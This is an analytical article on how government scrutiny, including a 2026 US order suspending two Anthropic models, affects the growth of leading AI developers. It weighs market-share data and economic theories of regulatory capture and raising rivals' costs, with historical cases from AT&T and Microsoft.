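# Regulatory scrutiny of leading AI developers and the companies' political responses

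## What regulatory scrutiny is and when it limits a company's growth

Regulatory scrutiny of AI developers consists of the investigations, information demands, lawsuits, orders and credible threats of rules that governments direct at the companies building the most capable AI models, whether or not a new rule follows. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Five months later, Anthropic held the largest stock offering on record, with 980 million shares at $83 each, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). We cannot tell from the offering alone whether the order did little to Anthropic's growth or whether the company would have been even larger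 without it.

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google, part of Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook, builds its own AI models. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, sells the Grok models and is a newer rival for business customers.

The US Commerce Department runs export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain technology to foreign buyers. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department share antitrust enforcement. The Pentagon buys AI systems and can stop buying them. Congress writes federal law, state legislatures pass their own AI laws, and state attorneys general bring lawsuits. The European Commission enforces the European Union's competition law and parts of its AI Act. Local authorities grant or refuse permits for data centres.

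### Being ahead and being dominant

A leading developer is a company whose models are among the most capable and which holds a large share of an AI market. There are several AI markets, and different companies led them in 2026.

OpenAI leads in consumer chat. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, by the company's own count in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026). Its measured market share depends on the metric. Graphite estimated that ChatGPT took more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). Three months earlier, Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) had put the share under half, with consumers increasingly choosing Gemini. The share is unlikely to have risen thirty points in one summer, so the two figures almost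 certainly measure different things. For instance, counting sessions gives a heavy user far more weight than counting people does.

Anthropic is narrowly ahead in business sales on the best-known measure. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks what share of its customers pay each AI provider. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported 44.8% for Anthropic, 40.6% for OpenAI and 6.3% for SpaceXAI in October 2026. The index doesn't measure how much customers pay or use. It also leans heavily towards US firms, as The Decoder pointed out when Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Ramp warned at the time against reading its results as proof of a "definitive leader".

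Benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, give a third ranking, which changes quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on many metrics, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. The software vendor Improvado compared the same two models and found mixed results. One index showed a tie, another had Fable ahead but with overlapping error bars, and a third had Astra ahead.

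A dominant company has enough market power to raise prices or lower quality without losing most of its customers, which is more than any of these leads amounts to. There are reasons to expect companies that lead in AI to become dominant. In a July 2025 column, the law firm Proskauer listed the cost of chips, data and engineers, which keeps newcomers out, and a feedback effect in which more users lead to a better model. The firm left open when scale or an early start becomes anticompetitive dominance, which is a hard question in antitrust law generally.

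Falling prices suggest that the leading developers can't charge businesses whatever they like. Developers bill by the token, a short chunk of text, and Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a single month in autumn 2026, with new entrants likely to push it lower. This isn't conclusive, because the average also falls when customers move to a cheaper model from the same seller, and even a monopolist cuts prices when its costs drop. There is also some evidence that the leaders do have pricing power, since Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of business customers to cheaper Chinese models, and no broad price cuts in response to them.

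Perhaps more telling, many firms buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a customer that already has a second account is hard to exploit. In the October figures, 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI of any kind, while the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% of Ramp's customers, or about half of those that buy any AI, must therefore pay both companies.

The price test works badly in consumer chat, where many people pay nothing. The test there is whether OpenAI could make the product worse and keep its users. It has put advertising into the free version, and the ads reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) in under 200 days. OpenAI reports that its measures of user trust "remained strong". This evidence is relevant to market power but weak, because it comes from the seller and has no comparison group.

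### Two questions that need separate answers

People often confuse two questions about regulation and the leading developer. One is whether regulation limits that company more than competition does, which compares two pressures on a single company. The other is whether regulation makes it grow more slowly than its rivals, which compares the effect of one pressure across several companies.

Suppose every developer must wait three months for a government test before releasing a model. The wait lowers every developer's yearly growth by 20 percentage points, and competition lowers the leader's by another 5. Regulation then limits the leader's growth much more than competition does, but the leader keeps its position because its rivals must wait too. Now suppose there is no such test, and the government issues an order against the leader alone. The order lowers the leader's yearly growth by 3 points,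 and competition lowers it by 20. Competition is now the larger limit, but the order still weakens the leader's position relative to companies that aren't under one.

The evidence differs as well. Weighing regulation against competition requires estimating how the company would have grown without each of them, which nobody observes. Comparing the leader with its rivals is easier because growth figures exist for all of them, although the companies also differ in products, customers and luck.

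Strong competition makes an order to withdraw a product more damaging while it lasts, because the company's customers can switch to a rival the same day. The overlap in Ramp's figures suggests that many of them can. Competition may also make the damage easier to undo, since customers who switch easily can switch back.

### Binding and slack limits

A limit is a binding constraint if loosening it slightly now, while leaving all other limits unchanged, would make the company grow faster. Economists call the increase in growth the limit's shadow price. If the shadow price is zero, the limit is slack, even if it gets a lot of news coverage.

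Suppose only regulation and compute (chips, data centres and power) limit a developer's sales. Regulators have closed one country to it, leaving 120 million customers who want the product and can legally buy it. The company has enough compute to serve 100 million, so it sells to 100 million, the smaller of the two numbers.

| Situation | Customers the rules allow (millions) | Customers the compute can serve (millions) | Customers served (millions) |
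|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Regulators reopen the country | 140 | 100 | 100 |
| Company adds compute instead | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| Company later builds much more compute | 120 | 150 | 120 |

At the starting point, reopening the closed country adds no customers because the company lacks the compute to serve them, even though newspapers write about the closure and the company complains about it. Adding enough compute for ten million more customers adds ten million customers. After the large expansion in the last row, the rules limit growth and some of the new data centres stand idle. An unchanged rule can therefore start to limit growth because the company has outgrown its other limits.

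In practice, a company's limits seldom stop its growth entirely, and several can slow it a little at once. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that rising costs and a shortage of compute threatened Anthropic's business lead. CTV News reported that OpenAI reached a billion users later than it had expected, amid stronger competition. In October, Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, expected cheaper models to threaten both companies' revenue growth. Cash may also be a limit. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reported that Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules and has signed deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure. Demand may be another limit. In October, spending on tokens by Ramp's customers rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, which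 is slow for companies planning on that scale.

It is hard to compare the effects of slightly loosening each limit, because compute can be measured in chips but investigation has no equivalent unit. One way around this is to ask what the company would pay to ease each limit. Its actual spending is a poor guide to that. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025. Anthropic alone has to spend $70 billion on computing in the year after its offering. This gap does not show that compute is the tighter limit, because lobbying costs little and total spending does not show what the next dollar would buy.

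Finally, the test covers only small changes, and governments sometimes make large ones. In the example, cutting permission to sell from 120 million customers to 101 million would not affect sales, but cutting it to zero would stop them that day. A slack limit that may tighten suddenly is a risk even while it has no effect, which helps explain why investors in Anthropic's offering worried, as Ortutay reported, about a possible crackdown by the next Congress.

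### How scrutiny slows a company

Scrutiny can reach a company's growth through seven main channels.

- *Lost market access.* A government bars a product, or bars some customers from buying it. The June order did this to two Claude models. Revenue from the product stops at once, and customers start to look elsewhere.
- *Delayed releases.* The company has finished a model and cannot yet sell it widely. In mid-2026 OpenAI faced a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported. Since the top of the benchmarks can change hands within months, a delay of weeks may use up a good part of a model's time in front.
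- *Blocked deals.* An antitrust agency stops a merger or partnership, or investigates for so long that the parties give up. Proskauer's column described a Justice Department inquiry into whether Google had arranged its partnership with the chatbot company Character.AI so as to escape merger review.
- *Lost contracts.* Governments are customers as well as regulators. Negotiations between Anthropic and the Trump administration over military and intelligence use of its models failed early in 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*.
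- *Legal cost.* This includes lawyers, record-keeping and new internal systems. After the June order the law firm behind Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. An order against one company can thus create costs for others.
- *Management caution.* The company holds back a product or a feature so as not to provoke a regulator. This is the hardest channel to observe. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, and that keeping customer data for 30 days carried "real costs". It gave the prevention of misuse as its reason, and an outsider cannot tell how much, if anything, fear of the government added.
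- *Refused building permits.* A local authority turns down a data centre. The company's sales suffer only later, when it runs short of compute.

It can be hard to tell whether a permit refusal or a lack of compute limited a company's growth. If a town refuses a data centre and the developer then has to turn customers away, its accounts will show a shortage of compute, although a government decision caused it. Counting every such shortage as a lack of compute understates the effect of regulation, but blaming the permit overstates it if the company could not have obtained the chips or the power anyway. Lost market access is similarly ambiguous, because customers who leave during a suspension appear in the figures as a rival's gain.

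### Selective action and uniform rules

A selective action is a government measure that burdens one company but not its rivals, while a uniform rule applies to every company of a given kind or size. The difference matters mostly for relative growth. A selective action can make a leading company lose its lead even when the direct loss is small, whereas a uniform rule can slow a whole industry without changing the companies' ranking.

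The June order formally singled out Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent it to no other company. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the order 18 days later, which lifted the licence requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models", sold only by Anthropic.

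Anthropic objected that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what had alarmed the government, and that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a strong interest in saying so, but the objection shows that a standard's effect on a company's growth depends on which of its competitors must also meet it. If the standard applied only to Anthropic, customers would move to OpenAI and Google, whereas an industry-wide standard would stop all the companies at once and roughly preserve their positions. Anthropic asked for a uniform rule, in the form of a statutory process under which the government could block unsafe releases.

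In practice, the line between targeting one company and regulating the whole industry is blurred. Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure that summer, since OpenAI received a request to limit the release of GPT-5.6, though such a request is milder than an order to withdraw a product already on sale. Uniform rules can also affect companies very unevenly. A reporting duty that costs $10 million a year is negligible for a company with billions in revenue but may put a start-up out of business. Conversely, a rule that applies only above a certain model size or level of revenue may cover only the two or three largest developers, and a regulator with a small staff may enforce a general rule against the most famous company first.

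## What economic and political theory predicts

Economists have long suspected that some companies welcome regulation because it hurts their competitors more. George Stigler made the best-known version of this argument in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). A government can compel people, which no company can do, and he argued that an industry can use that power to collect a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products, or have the state fix prices.

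Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers to entry over cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. His example was the US quota on oil imports, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. The industry would have been as happy with half that sum in cash if refiners had not had to share it with every new refinery. Voters put up with such schemes because each voter loses little from any one scheme and has little reason to study it. The industry gains a great deal and can offer politicians money and votes.

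He tested the idea on trucks, which were taking freight from the railways around 1930. By the early 1930s every US state limited truck weights. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, so that trucks were little threat to them. These three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results.

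Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now identify it with the idea. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that leading developers will seek, and often win, licensing rules, compulsory tests or other requirements that newcomers struggle to meet. It also predicts that rules that mainly hurt the leaders will be rare.

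Stigler's theory is hard to refute. He accepted that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, burdens the regulated industry, but held that the same theory explains these exceptions. Since the railways' influence can explain a burden on trucks, someone can always attribute a burden on an AI developer to some other interest. A fair test requires naming the expected beneficiary before the outcome is known. A costly rule would then count against the theory if the leading developers opposed it, it left entry open and it helped no organised group.

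Stigler's strongest claim was that industries "as a rule" acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An essay in ProMarket gives that line as the prime example of his overclaiming. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a looser version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. A rule that large companies never asked for may improve health or safety on balance and still favour them, because they can better afford to comply. Peltzman's examples are US drug approval, which is harder for small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks closed.

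### Rules that cost rivals more

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a company gains by raising its competitors' costs. The older concern in antitrust was predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require such losses. Rivals cut their output as soon as their costs rise, so the company can immediately raise its price or take more of the market. A compulsory product standard, for example, may shut out rivals while costing the company almost nothing.

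Their model has one dominant company, which sets the price, and many small ones, which take that price as given. A rule pays for the dominant company if it raises the market price by more than it raises that company's own average cost. For a small change, and if the leader keeps its output the same, the price rises by

*rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + D ÷ (R × S))*

Suppose that rivals hold half the market and that a 1% price increase reduces total demand by 1% and raises rivals' supply by 2%. A rule that adds $2 to rivals' cost of producing another million tokens then raises the price by $1 per million tokens. The leading developer gains if compliance costs it less than $1 per million tokens and loses if it costs more. If customers would give up the product at the slightest price increase, the price barely moves and the leader cannot gain from the rule.

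*A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) showed that the same logic applies whether a company raises its rivals' costs itself or gets a government to do it. If a rule could not plausibly have raised the price by more than it raised the leader's own costs, profit at rivals' expense is a poor explanation for the rule. If it could have, that is only weak evidence of self-interest, because a rule can help consumers and enrich a company at the same time. In 1984 there was little decisive evidence that companies' self-interest alone explained rules of this kind.

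For AI, the theory predicts that leading developers will support requirements they already meet, such as safety tests they already run, and resist requirements that fall on them alone. It would be evidence against the theory if a leading developer backed a rule that cost it more per sale than it cost its rivals, and then lost business to them. The model's main premise is also doubtful for AI because it requires a company that can raise the market price, and price figures for 2026 are mixed on whether any developer can.

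### A fixed bill and a size threshold

Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that most research on raising rivals' costs deals with costs that grow with output. Many compliance costs are closer to fixed. An audit or a legal team may cost a developer about the same whether it has ten thousand customers or a hundred million.

Suppose a law costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a company with $50 million in sales and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. If the small company earned a 15% profit before the law, its $7.5 million profit would become a $2.5 million loss. To recover the full cost from customers, it would have to raise prices by 20%, while the large company would need to add two cents to a $100 invoice.

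The leading company gains from a fixed compliance cost if the cost forces a smaller competitor to close, or deters founders who cannot see how to cover it from starting a new one. While the smaller competitor stays in business, the leader may not gain, because a fixed cost leaves the competitor's marginal cost unchanged and the market price need not change.

Legislators can reverse the result by exempting small companies. Suppose the law covers only developers with at least $500 million in yearly sales.

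| Yearly sales | Cost as a share of sales, no exemption | Cost as a share of sales, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The start-up now pays nothing and the leader pays something, so the law favours the start-up. But the leader pays only 0.02% of its sales, which will not slow a company of that size. The burden is heaviest for the company that has just crossed the threshold, which pays a hundred times the leader's share of sales and may be its most serious challenger. A company just below the threshold also has a reason to stay there, because at a 20% profit margin it would need $50 million in extra sales to cover the new cost.

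A threshold holds the leading companies back much more when the cost of complying grows with a company's size. If only the most capable models must wait three months for a government test, the companies that make them lose three months of sales on their best products, while a start-up with a weaker model loses none. Whether regulation protects the leader depends on the kind of cost and on where legislators set the threshold. Economists have looked for such effects in privacy law.

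Stigler expected small companies to do better in politics than in the market, at least in industries with many firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8%. If AI politics works the same way, laws will tend to exempt start-ups even though the largest developers have the most money to spend on lobbying.

### When campaigners and companies want the same law

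In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, and found that some industry representatives were afraid he would get costly rules removed. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because the bars are their competition.

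In this account, regulators too have an interest in avoiding mistakes, enforcement costs and angry legislators, so they like simple rules that apply to everyone, even when a more flexible rule would achieve the same result at lower cost. Yandle noted that petrochemical plants had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a single target for the whole plant would have been much cheaper to meet.

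In AI, the Baptists would be people who worry about safety, children or jobs, and the bootleggers would be developers that expect to profit from the rules those people want. The same kind of alliance can form against a law, when people who sincerely fear their country falling behind in AI campaign alongside companies that would rather not comply. On this theory, AI laws should pass most easily when they have both kinds of support, and they should be simple and uniform. The June 2026 order does not fit the theory well because it targeted only Anthropic.

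An alliance is weak evidence of a company's motives. Anthropic's request for a statutory process to block unsafe releases would look the same whether the company thought the process necessary or expected its rivals to suffer more from it. A company's response to the details of a bill is better evidence. A developer that mainly wants safety should accept a version that costs it more than its rivals, while a bootlegger should oppose that version. If strict laws regularly passed with campaigners' support alone, against the united opposition of the large developers, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Yandle, who proposed the theory, described it in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* as "perhaps novel but crude".

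Rules that protect a company can also restrict it later. AT&T long held a protected monopoly over US telephone service. Yandle argued that microwave, computer and satellite technology then created better business opportunities, which the old rules barred AT&T from pursuing even though its own inventions had helped create them. AI methods change much faster than telephone networks did, so a developer that wins a rule suited to its current models may soon want it removed.

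### Quiet and noisy politics

Companies can shape the rules only if politicians listen to them more than to voters. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied when this happens by comparing how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers lead to layoffs and reorganisations, but the public seldom follows the rules that govern them. Political parties therefore left the subject largely to organised managers, who relied more on their lobbying skill and on legislators' deference than on campaign donations. The book's closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience is how much the public cares about an issue.

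Evidence from the United States is similar. American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith of well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. However, the Chamber acts on matters that unite business, and those are often prominent. The study doesn't measure how often a single company gets a favourable clause that nobody else has noticed.

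*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) revisited the theory after a decade of populism. Culpepper found that quiet deals were still common, but open political conflict tends to divide companies and lets governments play them off against each other. When the British government decided to restructure large banks after the financial crisis, the banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought for its own terms. Culpepper also argued that individual companies, especially the technology giants, were becoming more influential than business associations.

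A company can have influence without lobbying if the government depends on its investment. Hungary imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks while it made deals with German carmakers, whose factories were central to its growth. By the same logic, a government that relies on data-centre construction for growth might regulate the developers that pay for it more leniently than others.

For AI, this theory predicts that companies will usually get their way on technical definitions, reporting formats and size thresholds, and will often lose on subjects that voters follow closely, possibly including children's use of chatbots. Election spending could backfire, because a super PAC's advertisements about AI regulation make the subject more prominent. If companies repeatedly won on prominent issues where the public opposed them, that would count against the theory. Researchers should use polls or news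 coverage to measure an issue's prominence before the outcome, because a dramatic defeat itself attracts attention, which would make the theory look right even if it were wrong.

Yandle's theory and Culpepper's can both be right if public concern decides whether a law passes and companies influence the clauses that few people read. The theories seem to conflict because Yandle's bootleggers, the businesses that profit from a regulation, need a popular cause, while Culpepper expects public attention to weaken business.

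### Does AI tend towards monopoly?

The theory of raising rivals' costs is most relevant if AI has a dominant company or will soon have one. Some economists and lawyers think AI is close to a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, saw a strong tendency toward concentration in the market for the most capable models. Training a model is expensive and running it is cheap, so the average cost falls as customers are added. One company can also develop several models for different uses more cheaply than separate companies could. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition among less advanced models, and warned that leading companies might use "strategic lobbying" to keep newcomers out. They also saw a possible benefit of concentration, since a company without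 close rivals is under less pressure to release models before they are safe.

In 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A year later, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. When users compared answers, OpenAI's best model had only a 55.3% chance of beating Google's. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months. Korinek and Vipra still thought economies of scale could concentrate the market later. In their October draft, they contrasted the fierce competition in models with the market for the chips they run on, where, by one estimate, Nvidia supplied 98% of data-centre graphics processors.

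In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) put more weight on user data and the feedback effect in which more users lead to a better model. They argued that this effect and the cost of training may together leave only one or a few models for each kind of use. They doubted that freely downloadable models would change much, because companies that build on them still need computing power from a few large providers, and the licence may protect the company that gives the model away. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for instance, required Meta's permission for any application with more than 700 million users. Narechania and Sitaraman wanted governments to act early, because delay gives AI companies time to entrench themselves in politics as well as in the market.

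Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the fullest reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, arguing that training costs are small relative to the market. In their rough figures, a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run brings in more than $10 billion. If two companies each trained such a model and split the customers, the total cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, which is wasteful, but both could still make a profit. Customers may also keep paying for several models because some are better at code and others more pleasant to use. Many US businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, which fits that argument.

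Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that a developer who waits six months can match the best model at a small fraction of its cost. They cite an estimate that the cost of training to a given level halves every eight months. That estimate alone doesn't support the claim, because at that rate a $1 billion model would still cost about $600 million to match after six months and $125 million after two years. Their leading example also took longer than six months. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train and came out in March 2023, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a better model for just over $5 million. As Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, the $5 million leaves out the research behind the model.

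A further argument is that each small improvement in performance takes a very large increase in computing power, so a follower that accepts a slightly weaker model can save most of the money. This works if customers are happy with the weaker model. If they will pay much more for the best one, as a company might for software that runs its business, the leader can keep its advantage even when imitation is cheap.

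Goldstein and Salib also reject the argument from user data. Developers now improve models mainly by having them attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing whatever produced correct ones, so they need well-designed problems more than records of users' chats. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot with a billion users must keep pulling ahead. It is weaker for AI agents that do practical work, because they may learn a job best in the workplace, and Goldstein and Salib admit that they can't rule this out.

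Critics of concentration also worry about partnerships between AI developers and technology giants, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees these mostly as an efficient division of labour. The large company supplies money and computing power and the developer supplies expertise, which lets developers enter a market they could not otherwise afford. Most developers work with several such partners, so no single one can easily cut off their rivals. Barnett adds that leaders in digital markets often fall quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared. But those companies lost to Apple and Google, which are also large, so a change of leaders does not necessarily make a market less concentrated.

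What limits a leading developer depends on which side of this dispute is right. If rivals catch up in six months, a three-month delay that applies only to the leader uses up half its advantage. If the leader is years ahead, the same delay costs it some revenue but does little to help its rivals. If Stigler's conjecture is right, concentration would also matter for politics, because more concentrated industries can put more money into campaigns for legislation.

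### Why regulation and competition are not independent

A company that is losing customers to the leader can also compete by complaining to an antitrust agency, giving it evidence, or urging legislators to adopt a rule that the leader will find hard to meet. If the leader then loses sales because of an investigation, the loss looks like an effect of regulation even though a competitor prompted the investigation. The complaint may still have merit, since the companies a leader has shut out often know the most about how it did so.

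Regulation and competition can also make each other's effects worse. Suppose a developer would grow 60% in a year with no rivals and no government order against it. Rivals alone would reduce that to 50%. An order suspending its product alone would reduce it to 57%, because customers would have no alternative and would wait. With both, growth would fall to 40%, because customers would leave for rivals during the suspension. The combined loss is 20 points, 7 more than the sum of the separate losses. Those 7 points arise only when both pressures are present, so no calculation can assign them to either one alone.

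Growth attracts attention from rivals and governments, so investigations may be most common at the fastest-growing companies. Simply comparing investigated companies with others would then make scrutiny seem to help companies grow. A better method is to compare a company's growth just before and after a government action, and to do the same for rivals that the action did not affect.

Salop and colleagues also considered an extreme case in which companies that want a rule must outbid the companies it would hurt. If politics worked that way, the richest developers would seldom lose on a rule they cared about. Frequent losses would suggest that voters and officials have aims that companies cannot easily change with money.

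### Predictions to test

| Theory | Expected in AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Leading developers seek barriers to entry and often get them | Costly rules pass despite the leaders' opposition, leave entry open and help no organised group |
| Raising rivals' costs | Leaders support rules that cost them less per sale than their rivals, then gain customers or raise prices | Leaders support rules that cost them more per sale, and lose business to rivals |
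| Bootleggers and Baptists | Laws pass when campaigners and some large developers both want them | Strict laws regularly pass with campaigners' support alone |
| Quiet politics | Companies win on obscure clauses and lose on prominent issues | Companies keep winning on prominent issues against public opinion |
| Natural monopoly | One or two developers pull away and can raise prices | Followers match new models within months and win over their customers |

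## Evidence from earlier dominant firms and earlier regulation

Governments have put serious pressure on AI developers for only a few years. The telephone, computer and online advertising industries have much longer records, which researchers have used to test several of the theories about regulation and business influence.

### AT&T and its patents

In 1949 the US Justice Department sued AT&T, which owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities. Its subsidiary Western Electric made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its existing patents for free and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

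*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) examines how other companies used the 7,820 patents. Inventors must cite the earlier patents they build on, even when those patents are free, so citations give a rough measure of later innovation. The study compared 4,533 AT&T patents from before the lawsuit with other patents of the same year and technical class that had the same number of early citations. Both groups were cited at about the same rate until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the AT&T patents 17% more than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies. Four companies that already had rights to the patents did not cite them more, so a general boom in electronics is an unlikely explanation.

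The published version of the study (Watzinger et al., 2020) also found no gain in telephone equipment, the market the government had sued over. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so competitors had almost no one to sell to even though they could use the patents for free.

Langlois (2024), in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, argues that the decree only formalised what AT&T was already doing. AT&T bought so much electrical equipment that it benefited when its suppliers learned from its research, and in 1952 it held a symposium for which 35 companies paid $25,000 each. The argument is convincing for the transistor, which AT&T was spreading well before the decree, but less so for the other patents. AT&T had charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the sales price, and if free licences made no difference,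 it is hard to see why citations rose just as a settlement began to look likely. The citation study's main weakness is that it does not measure products or sales. Its $5.7 billion estimate of the extra patents' value is an upper bound, because it assumes that nobody would have made those inventions without the decree.

It is harder to tell whether the case slowed AT&T itself. The company's operating revenue rose 66% between 1950 and 1955, 38% between 1955 and 1960, and 51% between 1960 and 1965. The slower growth in the late 1950s is weak evidence of an effect, because regulators limited AT&T's returns and there is no similar company to compare it with. Investors do not seem to have minded the decree. AT&T's shares outperformed those of other large companies in early 1954, when its managers were discussing a settlement with the Attorney General, and did not fall back when the decree was issued.

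The ban on other businesses probably hurt AT&T more in the end. According to Langlois, it did not constrain the company in 1956, because AT&T had already decided to stay out of those businesses. As computing and telephony merged, the ban began to keep AT&T out of the new businesses that Yandle described. By the early 1980s, AT&T was willing to give up its local telephone companies to get rid of the decree.

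AT&T also had the support of the Defense Department, which relied on the company's laboratories. In 1952 the department helped AT&T get the lawsuit frozen on the ground that the Korean War effort needed the company. The Defense Secretary later warned that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". AT&T then listed the concessions it would accept, of which patent licensing was the only major one. A congressional inquiry in 1959 blamed the outcome on the Defense Department's lobbying and on an Attorney General who had little wish to pursue the case. This is a clear example of a dominant company escaping a break-up through political support, although the government's exact reasons remain uncertain.

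### Did the antitrust case hold Microsoft back?

Many people believe that antitrust scrutiny made Microsoft cautious in the 2000s and so gave Google room to grow. If that is right, an investigation can weaken a leading company even when the government wins few formal concessions.

By 1996 a start-up called Netscape had 85% of the market for web browsers. Microsoft, whose Windows ran most personal computers, feared that programs would soon run inside browsers and make Windows less important. It required computer makers to install its own browser, Internet Explorer, and threatened those that also offered Netscape's. The Justice Department sued in May 1998. By the time Microsoft settled in 2001, Internet Explorer had already beaten Netscape. The settlement left Microsoft intact but limited its conduct, and a panel of three experts supervised those limits for five years.

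The best statistical evidence of caution comes from business software. *Innovation and profitability following antitrust intervention against a dominant platform* (Thatchenkery and Katila, 2022) studied 78 US companies that sold programs for running firms' computer systems between 1998 and 2004. Microsoft sold the leading operating system for business servers and also competed in these companies' markets. It was strong in two of the five markets, databases and developer tools, and had almost no presence in the other three. The study compared how companies in the two groups of markets changed after Microsoft's antitrust settlement.

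| | Databases and developer tools | The other three markets |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's market share before the settlement | 16% and 15% | Under 2% in each |
| Microsoft's average growth rate after it | 5.4% | 19.3% |
| Companies naming Microsoft as a competitor, before | 91% | 66% |
| Companies naming Microsoft as a competitor, after | 66% | 60% |
| Change in number of private companies, 1998–2004 | −29.9% | −20.3% |

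Microsoft grew much more slowly in markets where it had been strong, and its competitors there worried about it less. The growth figures exaggerate the difference, because growing 19% is easier from a market share of 1% than from 16%. But Microsoft showed other signs of caution. It dropped its own version of the programming language Java, which outside developers had found useful, after the case revealed that it was partly meant to hurt competitors. Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft when the government sued, has said there is "no doubt the antitrust lawsuit was bad for Microsoft".

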